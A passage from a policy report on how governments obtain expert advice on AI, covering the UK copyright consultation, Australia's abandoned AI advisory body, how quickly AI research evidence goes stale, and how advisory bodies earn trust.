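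### A call for evidence on copyright and AI

A government that issues a public call for evidence does not need to appoint anyone. Officials write a paper that sets out the problem and some options, publish it with a closing date, sort through the responses, and advise ministers on what to do. The consultation can start as soon as the paper is written. The difficulties come later, as the UK found when it asked how copyright law should treat the books, songs and pictures that developers use to train AI models.

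The call opened on 17 December 2024 and closed ten weeks later, on 25 February 2025. It offered four options:

- leave the law alone;
- require developers to get a licence in every case;
- let developers use copyright works freely for training;
- let developers use them unless the owner opts out, with rules on transparency.

The government said it preferred the opt-out. It received 11,520 responses, 10,110 through an online form and the rest by email. *A year on from UK government consultation on copyright and artificial intelligence* (2026), an article by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, reports that 88% of those who used the online form supported compulsory licensing, 7% wanted no change and only 3% chose the opt-out.

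These figures don't measure public opinion as a poll would, because people chose whether to respond, and most of those who did were rights holders or worked in the creative industries. Many sent template letters written by campaigners, according to the UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Officials read every response individually, but extra copies of the same argument added no evidence. Ministers could still use the numbers to gauge how much organised opposition they would face.

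The responses didn't settle the factual questions. More than a year after the call closed, the government still described its evidence on how copyright affects AI development in the UK as "limited and uncertain". This is a weakness of the format, because a call for evidence collects what people already know and are willing to share, and nobody who receives the responses has the job of finding out the rest.

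Parliament set the deadline for an answer, rather than the consultation itself. While the call was open, copyright became a major dispute in debates on a data bill, and the resulting act required ministers to report within nine months. *Report on copyright and artificial intelligence presented to UK Parliament* (Wilkins, 2026) dates the start of that period to 19 June 2025. The government published its report on 18 March 2026, the last day allowed, 15 months after the call opened and nearly 13 months after it closed.

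Ministers dropped the opt-out without choosing a replacement. They said they would gather more evidence and wouldn't change copyright law until they were confident that reform would work. That may well have been wiser than pushing through the opt-out, which artists disliked and some AI companies found too strict. But artists and developers had waited over a year to learn that the law would stay as it was for now.

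Follow-up has been patchy. In August 2026 the government told petitioners that it would look at best practice on disclosing training data, as part of a review announced in March. On 13 October Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the parliamentary committee for culture, wrote to a minister to ask which department now led on the subject. Her letter, the House of Commons' *AI and copyright* (2026), said this was unclear after a reorganisation of government. She also asked about a further consultation, on digital copies of people's faces and voices, which was supposed to open that summer. Journalists can still call the former chair of a commission after it ends, but after a call for evidence only officials know the material, and a reshuffle can move them to other posts.

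### Adding up the delay

The time from question to advice has three parts for a one-off body:

delay = start-up time + study time + review time

Review time is how long it takes outside experts, the members or the convenor to check the draft. An existing standing body has no start-up time, but it may be busy, so the new question has to wait:

delay = queue time + study time + review time

If study and review take equally long for a standing body and a new one, the standing body is faster only when its queue delays the work less than setting up a new body would. The numbers below are illustrative.

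| Months (illustrative) | Before the study begins | Study | Review | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-off body | 5 | 9 | 3 | 17 |
| Standing body, short queue | 2 | 9 | 3 | 14 |
| Standing body, long queue | 8 | 9 | 3 | 20 |

In this example, the standing body finishes first if its queue is shorter than five months. That limit changes if the two bodies work at different speeds. If the standing body's staff already know the field and finish the study two months sooner, the limit rises to seven months. If they save no time on the study and extra layers of review add four months, it falls to one month. The US Office of Technology Assessment usually took 18 months or more to produce a full report, so a permanent office can easily lose during study and review whatever time it saved at the start.

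Queues also grow if an office accepts more requests than it can complete. If it can finish four studies a year and accepts five requests, for example, it falls behind by one study each year, and each study in the backlog adds three months to the wait. After two years a new question waits six months, and setting up a temporary body in five months would be quicker. The office can avoid this by hiring more people or by turning requests away, as the American and British parliamentary offices did when they screened proposals. Screening keeps the wait short for accepted questions, but anyone whose question is refused has to look elsewhere.

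A standing body can take up an urgent question first, as President Clinton's bioethics commission did with cloning, but this delays its other work. A government can run several temporary bodies at once, so one question doesn't have to wait for another, as long as enough experts have time to serve.

Start-up times vary so much that neither kind of body is generally faster to set up. California's governor turned to outside experts on the day of his veto, and the Australian expert group met within five weeks, but the White House took 14 months to name the first outside members of its current science council.

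The formula also stops when the advice arrives, and much of the waiting comes after that.

| Case | From set-up to advice | From advice to the government's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Warnock Committee | 2 years | 6 years to the main law |
| California working group | 9 months | 3 months to the law |
| Australian Senate committee on AI | 8 months | 16 months to a response |
| UK call for evidence on copyright | 10 weeks to collect responses | 13 months to a decision not to legislate yet |

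The government took longer to decide than the advisers took to give their advice in every case except California. Four cases are too few for a general rule, and the UK figure includes the time officials spent reading. But a minister who wants a faster result may gain more by promising to answer within three months than by deliberating over which kind of body to convene.

A one-off consultation also starts late, because somebody must decide to seek advice before there is a body to give it. Britain took four years to do so after the first IVF birth. A standing body that picks its own topics can notice a problem and begin work without being asked, which may save more time than any difference in start-up time.

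### Australia's permanent body that never met

Australia tried to set up both kinds of body for AI in the same year. Husic's temporary group was at work within weeks. In the May 2024 budget, the government announced a permanent AI Advisory Body, which was supposed to build on the temporary group and have members from universities, business and civil society. News reports give A$21.6 million as the body's funding, but that sum also covered changes to the National AI Centre, which helps businesses adopt AI.

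The industry department advertised the places and received 275 applications. It spent A$188,337 on recruitment, background checks and independent advice on whether the process was fair, according to Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, which described documents that the Senate had forced the government to release. By February 2025 the department had a shortlist of 12 people and Husic had asked them for their paperwork, but they then heard nothing for six months.

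In May 2025 Husic lost his post in a reshuffle and Tim Ayres replaced him. By early August Ayres had decided not to go ahead. His office let the department tell the 12 nominees but not the other applicants. The public found out in December, when the department answered a written question from an opposition senator.

The dates suggest that picking the experts took about nine months and that the shortlist then sat with ministers for another six, although news reports often say the picking took all 15. Nine months is still far longer than the temporary group took to start up, because permanent appointments attract more checks and open competition takes longer than a minister phoning people he has heard of. But the government then had its 12 names, and its choice not to appoint them, rather than the recruitment, kept the body from meeting.

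The case therefore tests the formula only in part, because the rule about queues compares a new temporary body with an existing standing body, and Australia had none. A new standing body would also have needed time to start up before it could answer its first question, but it would have done so only once. A nine-month start-up followed by ten studies adds less than a month to each (again an illustration), whereas ten temporary groups would each have to start from scratch. Governments save that time only if they keep the body long enough to use it, and this one didn't survive a change of minister.

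In its talking points, the government cited the "rapidly evolving landscape of AI" as a reason for scrapping the body and said it was prudent to rethink how to get expert advice. The replacement is an AI Safety Institute inside the industry department, with about A$30 million over four years. It tests AI models and looks for gaps in the law. Evans (2026) reports in *AI Body Scrapped After 15 Months of Preparation and $188K Spent* that a spokesperson later called the institute "more dynamic and responsive". For other advice, the department said it would use existing channels and "targeted consultations".

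A panel of 12 outsiders who meet every few months can't test a new model in the week it comes out, but the technical specialists at Australia's AI Safety Institute might be able to. The institute is permanent and also consults outside experts, so Australia kept a lasting source of expertise but gave up a group of advisers who don't work for the minister. Civil servants can tell a minister in private that a policy is wrong, but they can't easily say so in public.

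In a 2025 press release, *LABOR SILENCES BUSINESS AND PANDERS TO UNIONS ON AI*, Alex Hawke, the opposition's industry spokesman, said the decision left business without a voice. Pocock, by contrast, accused the government of repeating "industry lines" and wanted it to listen more to independent researchers, according to Startup Daily's *Albanese government scraps AI advisory board plan* (2025). Toby Walsh, an AI researcher who had sat on the temporary group, feared that Australia would miss its chance to prevent harm, as he thought it had with social media.

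Fraser, a legal scholar at Queensland University of Technology, attributes the decision to a change of policy. Husic wanted "mandatory guardrails", binding rules for high-risk AI, and two and a half years of consultation and expert advice had gone into them. Fraser says the plan "evaporated" when Husic left. The Productivity Commission, which advises the government on the economy, had also urged it to put the guardrails on hold.

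Fraser's explanation seems to fit the dates better than the official one. AI was already moving quickly when the government announced the advisory body in May 2024, and that was a reason for having one. The talking points are also poor evidence of motive, since ministers' staff wrote them in case anybody complained. The advisory body may still not have been worth the money, and the new minister may have been right that he didn't need a panel designed for a policy he was about to drop.

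AAP's *AI on a budget* reports that a Senate hearing was later told the replacement institute would have a fraction of the funding of similar bodies abroad, though Ayres defended what it could do. By late 2026 the joint select committee was recommending a dedicated parliamentary committee to monitor AI. Parliament's Joint Committee of Public Accounts and Audit had earlier asked for something similar with a basis in law, according to its *Audit Committee recommends whole of government framework for AI use*. These would be committees of politicians rather than experts, and politicians may recommend committees simply because they like having them. But the joint select committee was itself a temporary inquiry, and after three months on the subject its members didn't think one report would be enough.

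### What ends with the body

When a temporary body closes, its report stays on a website, but most of its knowledge and contacts are lost. Staff return to their departments or universities with a good idea of which witnesses were reliable and which options looked promising but did not work out, and little of this is in the published text. A researcher who would have answered a call from the secretariat within a day may not answer one from a stranger two years later.

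The duty to follow up also ends, and this loss probably does the most harm. When the Australian government dropped the guardrails, the expert group that had worked on them no longer existed, and its members could object only as private citizens. There was also no one on the Senate committee to complain that the response took 16 months. A convenor can reduce this loss by giving the job to somebody else, as California's law does by requiring a state department to review the thresholds every year. The department can at least notice when a definition is out of date, although it can't explain what the three experts had in mind.

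Closing also has advantages, because a body with an end date has to stop reading and start writing. The joint select committee covered 13 areas within its 102 days, and a permanent committee would be unlikely to work that quickly. Three months of hearings can't replace a careful study, but a decent report delivered before the vote is often more useful than an excellent one that comes too late.

Temporary advisers also don't depend on the people they advise for next year's budget. They can tell a minister something unwelcome, or conclude that a problem needs no further study, without risking their jobs. A permanent office will rarely say that its subject no longer needs much attention. This freedom has limits, since experts may hope for another appointment, and temporary bodies quite often recommend permanent ones. Anne McLaren helped to propose a licensing authority for embryo research in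 1984, and after Parliament created it she served on it for about ten years.

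## How expert evidence goes stale

Expert advice can go out of date in three ways. The technology may change after a report comes out. The studies the report cites may already have been old when its authors read them. And the authors' own knowledge may be out of date because they stopped doing research years before anyone asked for their advice.

Suppose a parliament asks a committee whether AI can read X-rays reliably. The committee stops considering new findings in September 2026, its evidence cut-off, and publishes its report in December. The best trial it can find tested a model released in December 2023, and the committee's radiologist last worked with such systems in 2021. By December 2027, the report is one year old, but the model in the trial is four years old and the radiologist's experience with such systems is six years out of date.

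Updating the text in a new edition wouldn't help much if the committee cited the same trial again, nor would a new radiologist if there were no newer trial to read.

### How long medical evidence lasts

Medicine has the best measurements, because doctors rely on summaries of research and several teams have checked how long those summaries stay current. In *How quickly do systematic reviews go out of date?*, Shojania, Sampson and colleagues (2007) looked for evidence newer than 100 systematic reviews, which gather all the trials on a question by a set method. They judged that a review needed updating if new trials changed the statistical significance of a main result, changed the size of an effect by at least half, or revealed something a doctor would want to know, such as a new harm.

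The median review lasted 5.5 years before it needed an update, but 23% needed one within two years and 7% on the day they came out. Much of the early ageing happened before publication. Within a year of publication, 15% of the reviews needed an update, compared with only 4% within a year of the last search for trials. A reader who wants to know how old a report is should therefore check the evidence cut-off rather than the publication date.

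Guidelines for doctors seem to last about as long as systematic reviews. Oxman, Schünemann and Fretheim (2006), in *Improving the use of research evidence in guideline development*, describe a check of 17 guidelines from a US health agency. The researchers who did the check estimated that about half the guidelines were outdated after 5.8 years and that at most 90% were still valid after 3.6 years. They searched for newer publications and surveyed the experts who had sat on the original panels, according to *Current Validity of AHRQ Clinical Practice Guidelines* (2002). However, 17 guidelines is a small sample.

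These averages hide big differences between kinds of advice. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) kept "living" guidelines, updating them one recommendation at a time. McFarlane, Mercer and colleagues (2024), in *Lifespan of COVID‐19 living guideline recommendations*, followed 1,182 of these recommendations until NICE changed or withdrew them, or until August 2022. The median lifespan was 739 days, compared with about five years for ordinary NICE guidelines in an earlier analysis. Recommendations about drugs lasted 335 days, while those about other treatments, such as breathing support, lasted 775.

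Recommendations based on expert consensus also lasted longer than those based on quantitative studies (739 days against 321). This doesn't mean the consensus was more accurate, because a new trial can overturn a claim about a drug within weeks, but few researchers run trials to test a committee's view on how to organise a clinic. The lifespans also depend on how hard NICE looked for reasons to change its recommendations, and everyone who wrote the study worked at NICE.

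New evidence usually confirms the old advice. Oxman and colleagues describe a project that spent a year looking for research relevant to 20 cancer guidelines. It found 80 new pieces of evidence, but only 19 led to changes, in six guidelines. *Time to Update and Quantitative Changes in the Results* reports that results and conclusions change in only 3% to 9% of updates to reviews by Cochrane, an international network that produces systematic reviews.

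Shojania and colleagues used a looser test when they found that 57% of their reviews needed an update at some point, which is why their figure seems at first to conflict with that range. Their test could count a review as out of date because a treatment turned out to be half as effective as doctors first thought, even if it was still worth recommending.

### AI research is old when it comes out

Medical evidence goes out of date mainly because researchers learn more about the same drug, but evidence about AI also goes out of date because companies replace the product. Most of the available measurements concern large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and most come from medicine.

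Kim, Landman and Sundaram examined 5,343 medical papers on generative AI for the *Journal of Endourology* in 2026. The newest model in each paper was a median of 14.2 months old at publication, and for 94% of the papers a newer release was already available. These figures come from Gabashvili's *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026), which cites the study and reports a similar audit of 1,845 publications from many fields, dated from 2023 to November 2026. Gabashvili found a median age of 15.6 months overall and 14.2 months for health-related publications. The match between the two medical figures is reassuring, although the audits may share many papers.

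Gabashvili also checked whether, by the time each paper came out, the developer had released a successor to the chatbot it tested. Among papers whose chatbot had an identifiable successor, this was true of 69% in 2023 and 97% (690 of 711) in 2026. The 2026 figure is more reliable than the trend. ChatGPT only appeared in late 2022, so papers from 2023 could hardly test old chatbots. She also took nearly all the early papers from existing reviews but found nearly all the recent ones through her own searches.

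Slow journals are only part of the reason, because most of the delay comes before submission. Gabashvili could find submission dates for about a third of the articles. In those, the model tested was a median of 299 days old when the journal received the manuscript. Review and production took another 137 days.

The most rigorous studies tend to use the oldest models. In *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026) mapped 11,628 research records and could date the model in about half of them. The average lag between a model's release and the paper grew from about four months in early 2023 to about 18 in mid-2026. The median age of the model tested was 21 months in randomised trials and three months in preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review.

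Bin Tareaf and colleagues blame the choice of model rather than the length of trials. Of the randomised trials, 62% tested a model family that its developer had stopped updating. Among studies of families still in development, the trials were no further behind than other studies, though there were only 22 such trials. Their conclusion seems too strong, because slow research and a poor choice of model are hard to separate with these data. A trial that began with a current model in 2023 would count as a trial of a discontinued one if the developer stopped updating that family before the researchers finished.

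Measuring by age also ignores differences in capability between models released at the same time, and a company may release a cheap, weak model on the same day as its best one. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) therefore measured how far the tested model was from the most capable one available at the time. The search covered 112,303 records and found 18,574 papers that tested a language model on a practical task. For 12,668 of these papers, the tested model could be scored on an index that the research group Epoch AI builds from many standard tests. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150 on this index.

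The median paper's best model was 10.45 points behind, about 1.3 times the gap between Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. This shortfall grew by about four points a year.

The median gap of 10.45 points is uncertain, because most researchers don't state when they ran their tests. Where Gringras and Salahshoor found no date, they assumed that the tests took place six months before publication. Assuming a full year instead cuts the median gap to 3.83 points, and assuming no delay raises it to 14.84. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and that they could score, the gap was 3.52 points. Researchers careful enough to record the date may also choose better models, or the 10.45 figure may be too high. Gringras and Salahshoor also used an AI model to read the papers, and they estimate that their search found about 60% of the relevant ones. It still seems safe to conclude that most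 papers test something weaker than the best model.

The same delay may also matter more each year. In *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science*, Trišović (2026) traced the use of 62 models across more than 108,000 papers that cited them. She defined a model's lifespan as the time its use stays above half of its peak, and found that lifespans were 23% shorter for each later year of release. At that rate, a model released three years after another would have a lifespan less than half as long.

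Trišović's data end in 2025, so the calculation includes recent models only if their use had already peaked, which biases the result towards short lifespans. The result held when she set a minimum age for models, but the figures for the newest models should still be treated with some caution.

### An old model doesn't make a finding false

None of these audits shows that the papers are wrong, as Gringras and Salahshoor themselves point out. A careful test of a 2024 model still describes that model correctly in 2026. It becomes misleading when someone applies it to a different model, and authors often encourage this. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of the abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" in general rather than the model tested.

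Gringras and Salahshoor found no significant difference between papers with negative results and papers with positive ones in how far the models tested were from the best. But they didn't rerun any of the tests, so nobody knows how many of the negative results would hold on a current model.

The medical and AI figures aren't directly comparable. Shojania and colleagues measured how long it took new evidence to change a result, while the AI audits measured how long it took a company to release something new, which may not change the result. A median of 14.2 months for AI and 5.5 years for medicine therefore doesn't mean that AI findings become false four or five times as fast.

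In *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, Iacono (2026) suggests judging separately how long each claim will hold. Scores, rankings and statements about what AI can do may need checking after a single model release. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4o reportedly solved 33.2% of the problems in a well-known software test and its successor GPT-5 solved 74.9%, though the test set-up also changed. Findings about people and institutions, such as whether students trust a chatbot or how it fits into a hospital's routine, often last longer. Iacono based his scheme on 40 hand-picked papers and hasn't tested how well it predicts which claims will fail, but it still seems more sensible than giving a whole report one expiry date.

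Evidence that AI can do something also goes stale more slowly than evidence that it can't. If a model from 2024 could write a convincing scam email, later models almost certainly can as well, unless their developers block it. But if the 2024 model failed to find a flaw in a piece of software, that is weak evidence that a model from 2026 would fail too. A report that relies on old tests will therefore tend to understate what AI can do, including its benefits and dangers.

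### The average age of evidence in use

An advisory body can estimate how old its evidence is when people actually use it:

average age = age of the cited evidence at the cut-off + time from cut-off to publication + half the interval between editions

A report's evidence ages between the cut-off date and publication, and keeps aging until the next edition replaces it. If people consult the report evenly over that period, the average age of the evidence since the cut-off, when they read it, is the delay before publication plus half the time between editions.

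Suppose a body publishes once a year, three months after its cut-off, and cites papers like those in Kim's audit. The average age of its evidence is 14.2 + 3 + 6 = 23.2 months. Publishing every four months instead would take three times as many editions and lower the average by four months, to 14.2 + 3 + 2 = 19.2 months.

Using fresher evidence can keep advice more current than publishing more often. The preprints in Gabashvili's audit tested models with a median age of 218 days, or about 7.2 months. Evidence in a yearly edition that relied on papers like these would be 16.2 months old on average. A body that relied on the older papers and took three months to process each finding couldn't get below 17.2 months, even if it republished continuously.

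| Months (illustrative) | Age at cut-off | Cut-off to publication | Half the interval | Average age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly edition, published papers | 14.2 | 3 | 6 | 23.2 |
| Edition every four months, published papers | 14.2 | 3 | 2 | 19.2 |
| Yearly edition, preprints | 7.2 | 3 | 6 | 16.2 |
| Edition every four months, preprints | 7.2 | 3 | 2 | 12.2 |
| One-off report, in use for five years | 14.2 | 3 | 30 | 47.2 |

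Shortening the interval between editions by eight months helps as much as citing evidence that is four months newer. Which is easier depends on the body. An office with spare writers but no access to new research might prefer to publish more often, while a small secretariat with good laboratory contacts should probably spend its time getting newer results.

The real ages are likely to be higher. The 14.2 months is the model's age when the paper came out, but a committee also cites papers that have been out for a while. If the cited papers had been out for six months on average at the cut-off, the yearly edition's evidence would be 29.2 months old on average. The formula also assumes that each edition replaces all the old evidence, which authors in a hurry may not do.

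A one-off report has no next edition, so its evidence keeps ageing for as long as people use it. With the same numbers, it would be 17.2 months old at publication and 41.2 months old two years later. If Australia's Senate committee on AI had relied on studies like these, the models in those studies would have been about 33 months old by the time the government responded.

### Getting newer evidence

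Using preprints is the easiest way to lower the first term in the formula. Gabashvili estimates that the models tested in preprints were about 109 days newer than those tested in journal manuscripts, even when she compared preprints with manuscripts at submission rather than publication. That difference disappeared when she added more statistical controls, so it may have more to do with who posts preprints than with the format.

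Even a recent paper can contain old evidence. Iacono found three preprints, all posted on 15 July 2026, whose newest models were between 455 and 722 days old. Preprints also haven't been peer reviewed, so the secretariat or the members have to check the methods themselves, which takes time and lengthens the second term.

A body can also test current models itself or pay someone else to do it. If the results were a month old at the cut-off, they would be ten months old on average while a yearly edition was in use. But testing takes technical staff, money and access to the models, and testing an unreleased model also requires the developer's permission.

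A specialist can test directly, in a few days, whether a new model still makes a certain mistake, but not whether patients do better when their doctors use it. For the second kind of question, a body could keep using the older trial and rerun a few typical tasks from it on a current model. If the new model makes the same errors, the trial is probably still a fair guide. If it doesn't, the body should at least warn its readers that the trial may be out of date. Few researchers do this kind of retesting themselves. Only three of Iacono's 40 papers clearly repeated any of their tests on a newer model.

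### Updating between editions

Many organisations set a date for the next review when they publish their advice. Shekelle, Eccles and colleagues (2001), in *When Should Clinical Guidelines Be Updated?*, point out that a fixed date can waste money in a slow-moving field and come too late in a fast-moving one. The alternative is to watch for events that would change the advice, such as a major trial or a new product, and to update only the parts those events affect.

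During the COVID-19 pandemic, NICE updated its guidance as the evidence changed. Its staff searched for new studies every week, checked on important trials every month, and could call on a rolling panel of experts. On average, they published an update 29 days after the event that prompted it. An advisory body on AI could work the same way, updating test results every few months and the chapters on law or employment once a year. The International AI Safety Report, a survey of AI risks by a large group of experts, has issued updates between its main editions.

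Experts don't always need to do the monitoring themselves. Oxman and colleagues describe a comparison of full and limited searches for new evidence on six health topics. The limited search found fewer studies but missed none that the responsible experts considered important. Asking experts whether the advice was still current did not help, although the researchers who checked the 17 US guidelines had recommended it. A competent secretariat can probably do most of the monitoring and call in the members when it finds something important.

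But updating is hard to sustain. Of Cochrane's 8,141 reviews of treatments and other interventions from 2003 to 2024, 63% had no update, according to *Lifecycles of Cochrane Systematic Reviews (2003–2024)*. Some were too recent to need one, but many weren't. An update can require a lot of reading. *Systematic online living evidence summaries* gives the example of a review of pain research in animals, for which a repeat search after three years found 11,000 new publications to screen.

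Hassan, Tariq and colleagues (2026), in *The case for transitioning to living systematic reviews*, favour continuous updating. They write that reviews and guidelines often become outdated within 12 to 18 months, much faster than the survival studies found, but admit that continuous updating needs steady funding and adds to reviewers' workload. It can also produce false alarms, because each time analysts add a trial and recalculate, a result may look significant by chance. Most medical advice doesn't need continuous updating, and a body that updates everything this way will spend much of its budget confirming what it already said.

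Updates also do little about old inputs. A body that fills monthly updates with papers about discontinued models reduces only the last term in the formula, and a one-off body can't issue updates.

### Rotating the members

There is much less evidence about how quickly experts themselves go out of date. Some of what they know lasts. A statistician can spot a badly designed trial ten years after last running one, but practical familiarity with the technology probably fades much faster. According to Gringras and Salahshoor, papers from 2023 most often tested GPT-3.5, and by the end of 2025 the most common choice was GPT-4o. By the middle of the term, someone who left research in 2023 to spend five years on a council would have had little direct experience of the models that researchers were then studying.

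Oxman and colleagues suggested that the World Health Organization consider permanent guideline panels whose members serve fixed terms and rotate. Staggering the terms so that only some members leave at once helps, but perhaps less than it seems to.

If the four members of a panel all start together, serve four years and stop doing research when they join, their average time away from research rises from zero to four years, then returns to zero when a new panel takes over. Over the whole cycle, it averages two years. If one member leaves each year instead, the average moves between one and a half and two and a half years, which is again two years overall. Staggering terms avoids the worst period and means somebody always remembers the last report, but it doesn't reduce the panel's average time away from research.

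Shorter terms help keep a standing body's expertise current. With two-year terms, members would on average be one year past their appointment, though they would leave soon after learning the job. A better solution is to appoint people who continue their research, which is easier if the work is part-time or covers a single topic. The EU's Scientific Advice Mechanism is well placed to do this because it forms a new working group for each topic.

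Active researchers have less time for committee work, however, and many of those who know the most about the newest AI models work for the companies that make them. A body that insists on up-to-date members may therefore find it harder to get independent ones.

### Putting dates on claims

A body without the resources for any of this can still tell readers how old its evidence is. To take an invented example, "Chatbots give wrong answers to a third of medical questions" becomes misleading as soon as a better chatbot comes out. "In tests in March 2025, this version of this model gave wrong answers to a third of the questions" remains true, and a minister's adviser who reads it in 2027 can see that the result needs checking against newer models.

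Report writers often can't state when a model was tested or which version was used, because the studies don't contain these details. Among the papers that Gringras and Salahshoor could read in full, only 18% gave the date of the tests. Bin Tareaf and colleagues found that only half of the randomised trials that named a model specified it closely enough to identify the version. Gringras and Salahshoor have drafted a 13-item checklist for authors, though nobody has yet shown that researchers will follow it. They estimate that its three core items would take about two sentences in most papers.

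An advisory body can ask researchers for the details missing from important studies. If the researchers don't provide them, it can refuse to use the study for claims about current models.

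## How trust in an advisory body builds up and is lost

Most readers of an advisory body's report can't check whether its claims are right. Ministers and voters don't rerun the tests behind it, so they have to decide whether to trust the body that wrote it. A body that can't compel anyone to follow its advice depends on that trust for its influence.

### Whose trust, and in what

Different groups judge an adviser by different things. A minister wants useful advice that doesn't embarrass the government without warning. An opposition party wants to know whether the advice would have been the same with another party in power. Critics who accused the US Office of Technology Assessment of bias had the same worry. Scientists look at the methods and who took part. Most members of the public have never heard of the body and judge it, if at all, by the agency it advises.

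Close ties to government can make officials trust an advisory body more and other groups trust it less. Cash, Clark and colleagues (2002), in *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries*, describe a scientific committee closely tied to Canada's fisheries department that estimated cod stocks in the 1980s. Its estimates used catch data from the big offshore boats, which suggested a healthy stock, and left out the falling catches of inshore fishermen. Fisheries managers generally trust scientists who work closely with them, but the inshore fishermen distrusted the committee for the same closeness. The stocks then collapsed. The department later opened the process to more people, and early interviews suggested that this improved its reputation.

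The cod case is one of four behind a widely used theory of why people act on some advice and ignore the rest. The others concern water management, El Niño forecasts and crop breeding. Cash and colleagues published a journal version as *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003). They argue that advice works when its audience sees it as having three qualities:

- It is relevant (they say "salient") if it bears on a choice the person actually faces and arrives in time.
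- It is credible if the person thinks the science is sound.
- It is fair ("legitimate") if the person thinks the process was unbiased and took their concerns seriously.

Advice has to be credible, relevant and legitimate enough for every audience that matters, and excelling at one of these doesn't make up for failing at another. The Global Biodiversity Assessment, for example, was a large scientific survey meant for the governments that had signed a biodiversity treaty. They had little interest in the questions it covered and largely ignored it.

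Improving one quality of advice can weaken another. If officials help choose the questions, for example, the advice becomes more relevant, but outsiders may suspect that politics has influenced the science. Gopinathan, Hoffman and Ottersen (2018), in *Scientific Advisory Committees at the World Health Organization*, interviewed 35 senior WHO staff who convene advisory committees, but not the people who receive the advice, and found that the staff often faced trade-offs of this kind.

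The theory is useful as a checklist but hard to test. Cash and colleagues argue that the minimum levels exist but don't say where they are, so after any failure someone can conclude that the advice fell short on one of the three. The theory also concerns what people believe about an adviser, which may be wrong. Gopinathan and colleagues replaced "credibility" with "quality" partly because they wanted standards that don't depend on anyone's impression.

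### A record that people can check

According to Cash and colleagues, people who can't assess the science judge it by how the advisory body worked, who took part, and whether the body has been right before. A new body can have a good process and good people on its first day, but it needs time to build a track record.

In southwest Nebraska, farmers, local water managers and government scientists have worked together on models of their shared aquifer since the 1970s. The farmers and managers say which questions they want answered, and local technicians supply measurements from wells. In parts of Texas, local managers had no such ties to scientists. When they decided in the late 1990s that they needed to limit pumping, they lacked evidence that would convince voters.

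A simple calculation shows how a body's record could build trust. Suppose an observer thinks a new body is equally likely to be careful or careless, and that 90% of a careful body's reports turn out right, compared with 60% of a careless body's. Each report that turns out right then multiplies the odds that the body is careful by 1.5 (0.9/0.6), and each one that turns out wrong multiplies them by 0.25 (0.1/0.4).

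An observer who starts out 50% confident that the body is careful becomes 60% confident after one correct report, 77% after three and 88% after five. If the sixth report is wrong, confidence drops to 65%, and the body needs four more correct reports to make up the loss. These numbers are invented, but a body with high standards will always lose more trust from a mistake than it gains from a success, because people expected the success.

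An advisory body's track record depends on how many of its reports somebody has checked, not on its age. An office with five checked reports in five years has a better record than one with a single checked report in 20. A forecast for 2050 adds nothing to the record until somebody can check it. Judging a body by its record also assumes that the same people, or at least the same methods, produced all the reports. If a minister replaces everyone, the old record is weak evidence about the new members.

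Repeated dealings may also improve the advice, because a body that expects to be consulted again has a reputation to protect. But that concern can also lead it to avoid subjects on which its advice might annoy people.

### What a one-off body borrows

A one-off body has no record, so trust in it has to come from elsewhere, usually from a respected chair. If the chair's name makes the observer start at 80% instead of 50%, it has slightly more effect than three correct reports in the calculation above. The chair also has a personal reputation to lose, which partly makes up for the body's lack of one.

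An expert group can also benefit from its host organisation's reputation. Gopinathan and colleagues note that WHO often convenes experts for a single meeting to review evidence, and that these meetings aren't supposed to produce formal WHO recommendations. In 2016 the report of one such meeting proposed a tax on sugary drinks, and the proposal then circulated widely as WHO advice. The experts gained more influence than their meeting would have had by itself, while WHO risked being blamed if they were wrong.

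A programme can also borrow trust from local institutions. *Institutional partnerships enable long-term use of Earth observations in water security* describes a programme that supplied satellite data to water managers through regional centres. Placing the work in institutions that people in the region already respected made it seem legitimate, and working with leading scientists made it credible.

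A temporary body can also earn trust by working openly. It can publish its evidence, hold hearings in public and print its members' disagreements, as the Warnock Committee did. Observers can then check the reasoning before they know whether the conclusions hold up. This works better with specialists and campaigners, who are more likely to have time to read the evidence, than with the general public.

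### The Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution

Britain's Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution built its record over 33 reports, from its first meeting in 1970 until the government abolished it in 2011. Susan Owens, a Cambridge geographer, wrote the only full account of it, according to *Knowledge, policy and expertise*, a 2015 notice from the university's Centre for Science and Policy. Owens was a member from 1998 to 2008, but Fisher, an Oxford law professor who reviewed the book in *The Enigma of Expertise*, found nothing in it that read like an insider's defence.

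The Commission usually chose its own topics. By 2006 ministers had directed its choice only three times, according to *The Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution* by Lawton (the Commission's chair at the time), Owens and Eddy. The Commission also asked outsiders to comment on its shortlist. In its reply, *RCEP* (2005), the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, recommended a study of how governments carry out environmental policies. The Commission instead chose new materials, including nanoparticles, because industry was starting to use them with few rules in place.

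In 2006 the Commission had 14 part-time members, who typically served for about six years. They came from the natural and social sciences, and some had worked in industry or farming, but they didn't represent those interests. Members liked to call it a "committee of experts" rather than an "expert committee", meaning that no single discipline dominated. They reviewed the literature, visited sites and took written and spoken evidence. The government normally published a detailed reply within a year.

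Some of its reports changed policy quickly and others took many years, as these examples show.

| Report | Subject | What followed | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third, 1972 | Pollution in estuaries and coastal waters | Significant influence on the Control of Pollution Act 1974 | 2 years |
| Fifth, 1976 | One system to control pollution of air, water and land | Too radical for the government of the day; Parliament legislated in 1990 | 14 years |
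| Ninth, 1983 | Lead in petrol | The government reversed its position and backed lead-free petrol | Almost none |
| Eighteenth, 1994 | Transport, including road building to meet forecast traffic | No government response by 2006 | – |
| Twenty-second, 2000 | A 60% cut in carbon dioxide emissions by 2050 | The government adopted the goal in 2003 | 3 years |
| Special report, 2002 | Aviation | No government response by 2006 | – |

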